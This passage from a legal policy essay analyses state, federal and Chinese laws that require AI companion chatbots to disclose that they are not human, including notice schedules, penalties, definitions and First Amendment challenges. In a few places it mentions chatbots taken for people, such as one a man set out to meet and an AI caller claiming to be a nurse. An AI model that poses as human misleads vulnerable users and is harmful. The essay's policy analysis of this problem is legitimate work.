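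The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, raised First Amendment concerns. The restriction on memory also creates a problem, because a chatbot may not use what a child said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child. An adult who refused the age check would have the same problem.

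### Vulnerable adults

A document can prove a user's age but not that the user is lonely, confused or new to AI, and the American companion laws do little to identify such people. Eichen and Leong describe one set of duties towards everyone and another towards minors, but none specifically for older people or adults with cognitive impairments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, describes some users as caught in a "societal loneliness epidemic", but the law's special protections are for children.

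General consumer law fills part of the gap. The FTC's rule on targeted groups and Article 5(3) of the European directive can protect vulnerable adults, and the European Commission expects providers to consider them, according to its guidelines on the AI Act. Levy reports that eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. But such lawsuits usually come after the harm that a disclosure rule is supposed to prevent.

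A legislature could use old age as a trigger, for example by requiring hourly notices for everyone over 70. This would be easy to administer wherever operators already estimate ages, but age would be a poor guide to who needs help. If one in ten people over 70 had dementia, nine in ten notices would go to people without it, many of whom would find them insulting. Younger people with a brain injury or a learning disability would get no notices.

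Asking users about their health would be more precise but much more intrusive, and many wouldn't know the answer. Thongbue Wongbandue was still waiting for a dementia screening when he set out to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie", so he had no diagnosis to report. A relative might have noticed the risk before any company could. An app could let adults choose someone to manage its notices and settings, much as Adam's Law lets parents do for a child. This would respect the user's choice but wouldn't help people who have nobody to ask or who hide their relationship with the chatbot from their family.

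### Signs in the conversation

An operator can notice that a user seems confused without knowing of any diagnosis. The user might ask an AI companion what it had for dinner, offer to send it money for rent, or ask for its address. A duty triggered by such signs would depend on what the person seems to believe at that moment, so it would also protect a healthy 30-year-old who thought the companion was human.

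The state laws already require something similar for crises. All twelve require operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help, so software has to assess what users of any age write. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon require evidence-based methods, a requirement that Eichen and Leong think rules out simple keyword filters. In Georgia, the protocol must also cover self-harm related to eating disorders and include a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs.

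Distress and confusion call for different responses. If a user believes that a nurse is typing the replies, telling them that it is an AI corrects the mistake. A suicidal user who already knows that the companion is software needs help from a person, and an abrupt reminder that it isn't human could make things worse. Only Hawaii's law has a special identity rule for crises, and it restricts false statements rather than requiring an extra notice. That seems wiser than an automatic reminder whenever a user mentions despair.

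Software that detects confused users would produce many false alarms, because few conversations involve real confusion. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 do. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of alerts would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if the software responds only with a sentence saying that the user is talking to an AI, which takes a few seconds to read, but it is far too high to justify telephoning the user's family.

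The software has to process the messages to answer them, so the main new intrusion is what the operator infers and keeps. A record that a customer seemed confused on three evenings in May would be useful to a scammer or a company selling unsuitable insurance. A law could require the software to respond during the conversation and forbid the operator to store the assessment or use it for advertising. The operator might then struggle to prove that it had complied, though tests on invented conversations could supply some of that proof without records about real users.

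This trigger would also miss people who show no signs. A trusting customer who believes Emma is an employee may ask sensible questions about springs and buy a mattress. The customer's messages could be identical to those of someone who knows Emma is an AI.

### Whether everyone is vulnerable

Some scholars argue that anyone can be vulnerable, not only members of particular groups. A careful adult who would normally recognise a bot may fail to do so when grieving, ill or badly short of sleep, and many people who feel secure this year will not be next year. Digital services can also detect when an ordinary person is easiest to influence. The European Court of Justice did not adopt this view in Compass Banca, but the view exposes a gap in the age-based laws, since turning eighteen does not change how a chatbot affects a person.

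The persuasion experiments give the view some support. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's survey, the chatbot changed people's opinions even though nearly all of them recognised it as an AI. Openness to influence is evidently normal, but few respondents were mistaken about who was speaking, so the survey gives much less reason to think that everyone needs an identity notice.

Treating every user as vulnerable also defeats the purpose of a trigger, which is to separate the cases where a duty applies from those where it doesn't. The duty becomes unconditional, and legislators might as well write it that way. Calling everyone vulnerable could also make it harder to justify spending more effort on a man who thinks a chatbot has invited him to New York than on a student who uses one to check her spelling.

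A defender of the universal view can answer that anyone may become vulnerable, even though not everyone is vulnerable at the same time. The law could then respond to a person's present state, but this would again depend on signs in the conversation, which have limits. Or it could protect everyone by default and let people opt out. New York has done roughly this with age by letting adults unlock restricted features if they pass a check. No comparable check could show that someone is not lonely now or will not become confused later.

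## Unconditional and repeated disclosure

An operator that gives every user the same notice doesn't have to work out who is lonely, confused or under 18. Of the twelve states with AI companion laws, Eichen and Leong list five that require notice regardless of what a reasonable person would believe: New York, Washington, Colorado, Georgia and Rhode Island. All five also require operators to repeat the notice every three hours during continued use. Only New York's law is in force. The laws in Washington, Colorado and Rhode Island take effect in January, and Georgia's takes effect in July 2027.

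### New York's companion law

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to give clear and conspicuous notice, in speech or writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". The operator must give this notice at the beginning of any interaction, though this initial notice "need not exceed once per day", and at least every three hours while an interaction continues.

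Suppose a user talks to a companion from 7:00 to 7:30 in the morning and from 6:00 to 10:00 in the evening. The operator must give a notice at 7:00 a.m. and another at 9:00 p.m., three hours into the evening conversation. The evening conversation can begin without a notice because the user already had that day's opening notice. Somebody who opens the app for ten minutes twenty times a day may see only one notice. The law doesn't specify how long a pause ends an interaction, so a user who stops for dinner after two hours and fifty minutes might restart the three-hour count.

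The law also doesn't expressly let an operator replace the repeated notices with a permanent label. An operator could argue that a permanent label gives notice at least every three hours, but the label would have to stay conspicuous. The safest wording follows the statute and says that the user is not communicating with a human, since "I'm your AI companion" only implies it.

The definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, decide who gets this notice. The user must be a person using the companion for personal purposes within the state. The companion must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, which can be platonic, by doing all of the following:

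- keeping information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and encourage further use;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote; and
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or internal purposes, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant sold as a tool for office work might therefore be exempt even if a user confides in it every night.

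Only the attorney general can seek penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out, and the maximum is $15,000 a day. A service that gave no notices for 30 days could owe up to $450,000, regardless of how many users it had.

### Washington, Colorado, Georgia and Rhode Island

| State | Notice owed to adults | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, up to once a day, then every three hours | $15,000 a day |
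| Washington | At the start of the interaction, then every three hours | $7,500 per violation, and users can also sue |
| Colorado | At the first interaction each day and when asked, then every three hours or by a permanent label | $5,000 per violation, with each output counted separately |
| Georgia | Repeated every three hours | $10,000 per knowing violation, for each affected user and each day |
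| Rhode Island | Repeated every three hours | $15,000 a day |

The Washington State Legislature first considered a bill that required notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, but it then removed that condition. It did not adopt New York's limit of one opening notice a day, so a user who starts several separate conversations in Washington should see a notice in each. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that the law doesn't specify the form, location or exact contents of the notice, so operators may still have to argue about whether a particular notice, such as a line of grey text, was conspicuous.

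Colorado's schedule in the table comes from PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1263* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary confirms only that operators must tell users the service is AI. Georgia's law applies regardless of what users believe, but the penalty depends on what the operator knew. That penalty could also be the highest of the five. An operator that knowingly gave no notice to 100 people who used its companion every day for 30 days could face up to $30 million in Georgia, compared with $450,000 in New York.

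A law can require repeated disclosure without requiring it unconditionally. Connecticut requires a notice only if a reasonable individual would take the AI companion for a human, but when that condition is met, the operator must repeat the notice to every user every three hours.

### The definition in place of a trigger

According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Washington "mandates disclosure in all contexts", whereas California uses a reasonable-person standard. But Washington's law excludes ordinary customer service bots, certain video-game characters and some voice-activated speakers, so a person who mistakes one of these for a human has no right to a notice under it.

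An unconditional law has no trigger for disclosure, so its definition of a covered chatbot determines which products must disclose. The five states use three kinds of definition. New York, Georgia and Rhode Island base theirs on whether a product is designed to simulate a relationship. Washington bases its definition on what a product can do, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls a capability-based approach. Colorado covers any publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation. The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to four products.

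| Product | New York, Georgia and Rhode Island | Washington | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion that remembers users and asks how they feel | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| General chatbot that remembers users but never raises their feelings unprompted | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Storytelling bot with no memory of earlier sessions | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Emma, the mattress shop's sales assistant | No notice | No notice | No notice |

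The narrow laws cover only companions that ask unprompted emotional questions, and Eichen and Leong expect this condition to limit the laws most. A company could also stop its companion from asking "Are you still feeling sad?" unless the user has just mentioned being sad, then argue that New York's law no longer applies. Its users might be as attached as before, and as likely to think that a person was writing to them.

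These definitions also poorly cover the people who most often mistake an AI for a human. New York requires notice for users who downloaded an app advertised as an AI companion, most of whom know it is an AI. It doesn't require notice for a salon receptionist who takes a booking from a human-sounding agent, because a two-minute call doesn't simulate a sustained relationship. The law works better for AI that poses as a member of a dating site, where the user has little reason to suspect it. Such an AI probably meets the definition if it remembers the user, asks about his feelings and keeps up a personal conversation.

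McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are helping to draft chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for their own important products. An exemption in a definition can help a company more than a reasonable-person condition, because it removes the notice requirement and every other duty in the law, including those concerning suicide.

It is still easier to settle whether a chatbot meets the definition of a companion than whether users believe it is human. An investigator can check the company's records to see whether the chatbot stores earlier conversations or has instructions to ask about feelings, but would need a survey to find out how many users think it is human.

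### China's rules on human-like AI

China published a draft regulation in the last days of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as targeting addiction and other psychological harm from AI companions and chatbots. According to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), five government departments issued the final Interim Measures in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

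The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction. Within that scope, Article 18 combines three kinds of notice, as a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa shows:

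- Every user must learn that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person.
- A user who shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction must get a conspicuous reminder, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content.
- A user must get a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. In the translated article, however, the reminder appears in a separate sentence that applies to continuous use by anyone.

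China's two-hour reminder tells users how long they have been talking, which they may have lost track of, while New York's three-hour reminder repeats that the companion is an AI, which most users already know. A reminder about time suits concerns about dependence better, though it is no better tested. The pop-up for dependent users is harder to justify, because another reminder that AI wrote the messages may not help someone who is attached to it despite knowing that. The pop-up also requires providers to monitor conversations for signs of dependence.

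The final measures require fewer identity reminders than the draft, which also required pop-ups when people first used a service or logged in again (Mayer Brown, 2026). The draft would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. The final text drops this ban and encourages companionship services for elderly users, though it prohibits virtual relatives and partners for minors.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The top of that range is roughly what New York can seek for a single day. If a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or stop the service, which is probably a greater threat to a large company.

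### The GUARD Act

The most important federal proposal for an unconditional notice is the *GUARD Act*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate with members of both parties in October 2025. The original bill required a notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes afterwards. In a conversation lasting slightly more than three hours, a user would have seen seven notices, compared with two under New York's law.

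Roll Call reported that an amendment removed the 30-minute reminder. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the amended bill on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since.

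The U.S. Senate bill, as reported, would require every AI chatbot available to consumers to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human being. Operators would also have to program chatbots not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks. The penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill.

This notice would apply to far more than companion chatbots. The bill defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that aren't fully predetermined. It excludes software that gives only contextualised replies and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. Emma would probably be exempt if it could discuss only mattresses, but a general assistant used for spreadsheets would need a notice in every conversation.

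The committee kept a separate requirement that chatbots disclose, at the start of each conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals", that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. People could therefore see one notice that the chatbot is an AI and many about professional advice, even in conversations unrelated to those services.

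The bill's other main provisions would require age checks for companions and ban minors from using them. The EFF, a digital rights group, acknowledged that the amendment narrowed its scope but argued that the bill would still cause serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice. Its criticism of age checks doesn't apply to the opening notice, which an operator can give without knowing anything about the user.

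### The case for telling everyone

An unconditional duty gives operators more certainty. A company that knows its product is a companion can add the notice without having to judge whether a new voice or a better model has made the AI easier to mistake for a person. Reason Foundation's testimony on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, called for "clear, objective requirements on concrete product features". Requiring a notice at a stated time comes close to meeting that standard, although words such as "conspicuous" leave room for argument.

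The certainty helps regulators too. New York's attorney general has to show only that the law covers the product and that the notice was missing. The operator also can't improve its legal position by avoiding research into how many people mistook its product for a human.

An opening notice takes little time to read. Suppose it takes two seconds and 2% of users would otherwise think they were talking to a human, about the highest share consistent with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's survey. Users then spend a combined 100 seconds reading for each person whose mistake the notice corrects. If only one user in 1,000 would be mistaken, the figure rises to about 33 minutes. Even that seems worthwhile when the mistaken person might otherwise pay a stranger's rent or travel to meet someone who doesn't exist.

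The same calculation is much less favourable to reminders, because most people already know the truth after the opening notice. A reminder three hours later corrects only those who missed the notice, forgot it or came to doubt it, so users collectively spend far more time on reminders for each mistake corrected. Except for people with memory problems, repetition needs some other justification, such as providing a pause in a long conversation.

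Universal notice also reaches vulnerable people without requiring them to prove they are vulnerable. It would have covered Thongbue Wongbandue even if he had no diagnosis, though the label already on his screen did not stop him from setting out to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie".

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that people will stop reading notices they see everywhere. This fear is reasonable but largely untested. If every harmless chatbot opens with the same notice, people may ignore it when an AI on the phone claims to be a nurse.

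Supporters can answer that most of the fatigue would come from repetition, which a legislature can reduce while keeping the opening notice. New York's daily limit already does this for people who open an app many times. The GUARD Act's sponsors went further by dropping the 30-minute reminder. With fewer notices, operators can also use a different, more noticeable message when a user seems confused. Reducing repetition doesn't fully address the concern about notices that look alike, because a person who uses ten chatbots a day will still see ten opening notices.

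People who use AI for stories object that a notice breaks the illusion. A notice before the first scene need not do so, just as a title page need not spoil a novel. In a written story, the operator can put the notice around the story text so that the characters don't have to give it. Reminders are more intrusive, particularly from a voice companion without a screen, which has to interrupt the scene to give them. Colorado's permanent label avoids this interruption in text, but a speaker cannot display it.

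Another objection is that notices needlessly interrupt users who already know they are talking to an AI. A business can't easily also argue that disclosure drives customers away, because customers who already know have little reason to leave when told. The objection is stronger for isolated users, whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may hurt. That gives New York a reason to reconsider its three-hour reminder rule, but little reason to drop the notice at the start.

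Finally, a notice law may lead lawmakers or companies to think they have dealt with the dangers of companions. This hasn't happened in legislatures so far. All twelve states combined their notice laws with duties to respond to suicidal users, and New York added its restrictions on chatbots for children within a year of its notice taking effect. The risk is greater in companies, because a lawyer can check that the notice appeared on time far more easily than a safety team can show that the product isn't making people dependent.

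### What the First Amendment allows

A law that makes a company say something raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The Supreme Court gives governments more freedom to require statements about a commercial service.

The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of a service. A state can require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified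 nor unduly burdensome. Ohio didn't need a survey to show that the ad could mislead people, because the risk that clients would confuse fees with costs was self-evident.

The Court narrowed this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about California clinics that opposed abortion. State law required licensed clinics to tell patients about free or cheap public services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* didn't cover this notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

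Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they had no medical licence. This notice looks more like an identity notice because it states a plain fact about the speaker. The Court rejected it anyway, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. It put the burden on California to show a real harm and found nothing to suggest that women didn't already know the clinics were unlicensed. It also objected that a two-word billboard would need a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. But it said it wasn't questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

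These cases may not settle what happens when the conversation itself is the product. If a chatbot's messages count as fully protected speech, a court could apply a stricter test than the one for advertisements. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech at all. Even if it is speech, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) helps the states. The Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money went to charity, but said a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A duty to say "I am not a human" resembles that permitted disclosure, since it identifies the speaker without changing the rest of the message.

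### Conditional and unconditional duties compared

A conditional duty such as Maine's fits *Zauderer* closely. The duty applies to trade, and only where a reasonable consumer may be misled, so each required notice responds to a risk of deception. A business could still argue that the condition is too vague for it to know when it must disclose.

New York's duty is clearer but harder to justify solely as a way to prevent deception, because it applies even to users who know they are talking to software. A company could cite the case of the unlicensed clinics and offer a survey in which 98% of its users recognised the AI. The state could reasonably answer that the remaining 2% may include the people at greatest risk, and that one sentence a day is a much lighter burden than 29 words in 13 languages. The federal appeals court that covers New York has also allowed required factual disclosures for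 purposes other than preventing deception. In 2001 it upheld Vermont's requirement to label lamps containing mercury, which was meant to reduce pollution.

A more recent ruling supports the same conclusion. New York requires many businesses that set personalised prices to disclose that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. The National Retail Federation challenged this requirement as compelled speech, but a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case in October 2025, treating the disclosure as factual and uncontroversial. Nobody appears to have brought a comparable challenge to New York's AI companion notice in 2025 or 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the other four laws.

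The opening notice would probably survive such a challenge. The reminders are more vulnerable because the state would have to justify repeating a fact the user has just read. The state could cite user dependence, but it has no experiment showing that identity reminders reduce dependence. A court could therefore uphold the opening notice and strike down the reminders.

Other messages that these laws require are weaker still. California makes operators tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is more a judgement about the product than a fact about the speaker. The GUARD Act's statement that a chatbot "does not provide" psychological services could be controversial for a product that people use for that purpose.

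Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a duty to label every bot could burden expression, because bots are a new medium through which people inform, entertain and criticise. The duty could also threaten anonymous speakers. If the state accuses an account of being an unlabelled bot, a human author might have to reveal their identity to prove they wrote the posts. Some artistic bots depend on the audience not knowing whether a person or a machine is speaking, so a label would destroy the work.

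A reasonable-person condition doesn't protect an artist whose work is meant to be mistaken for human, because it exempts only bots that nobody would mistake. Limits on scope protect artists better. Maine's law applies only to trade, and New York's only to products designed to simulate a sustained relationship, so neither would cover an anonymous poet's bot account on a social network. New York's law also poses little danger of unmasking anyone, since companion apps are usually run by known companies. The GUARD Act has neither limit, so an artist who put a conversational character online for free could have to give notice at the start of every conversation.

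### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but it hasn't done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state regulation by executive order. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on First Amendment grounds, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. As Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains, an executive order doesn't have the same power to displace state law as an act of Congress. State notice requirements therefore remain binding unless a court or Congress removes them. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would spare state laws on child safety. That exception might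 protect the hourly notices for minors but not New York's notice for adults.

A broader threat emerged in September 2026, when Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Whether the bill would remove chatbot notice requirements depends on how it defines the laws it overrides.

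The GUARD Act would leave more to the states. It wouldn't affect enforcement of any state law at least as protective of chatbot users, so New York would have a good claim to keep its three-hour reminders, which the federal bill lacks. If it did, an operator there would have to give a notice at the start of every conversation under the federal rule and reminders under the state one.

Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals to protect children from addictive design and AI chatbots. The proposals compete with a package the House had already passed, which several senators had called "toothless". Until the two chambers agree, operators have to plan for the state laws that take effect in January.
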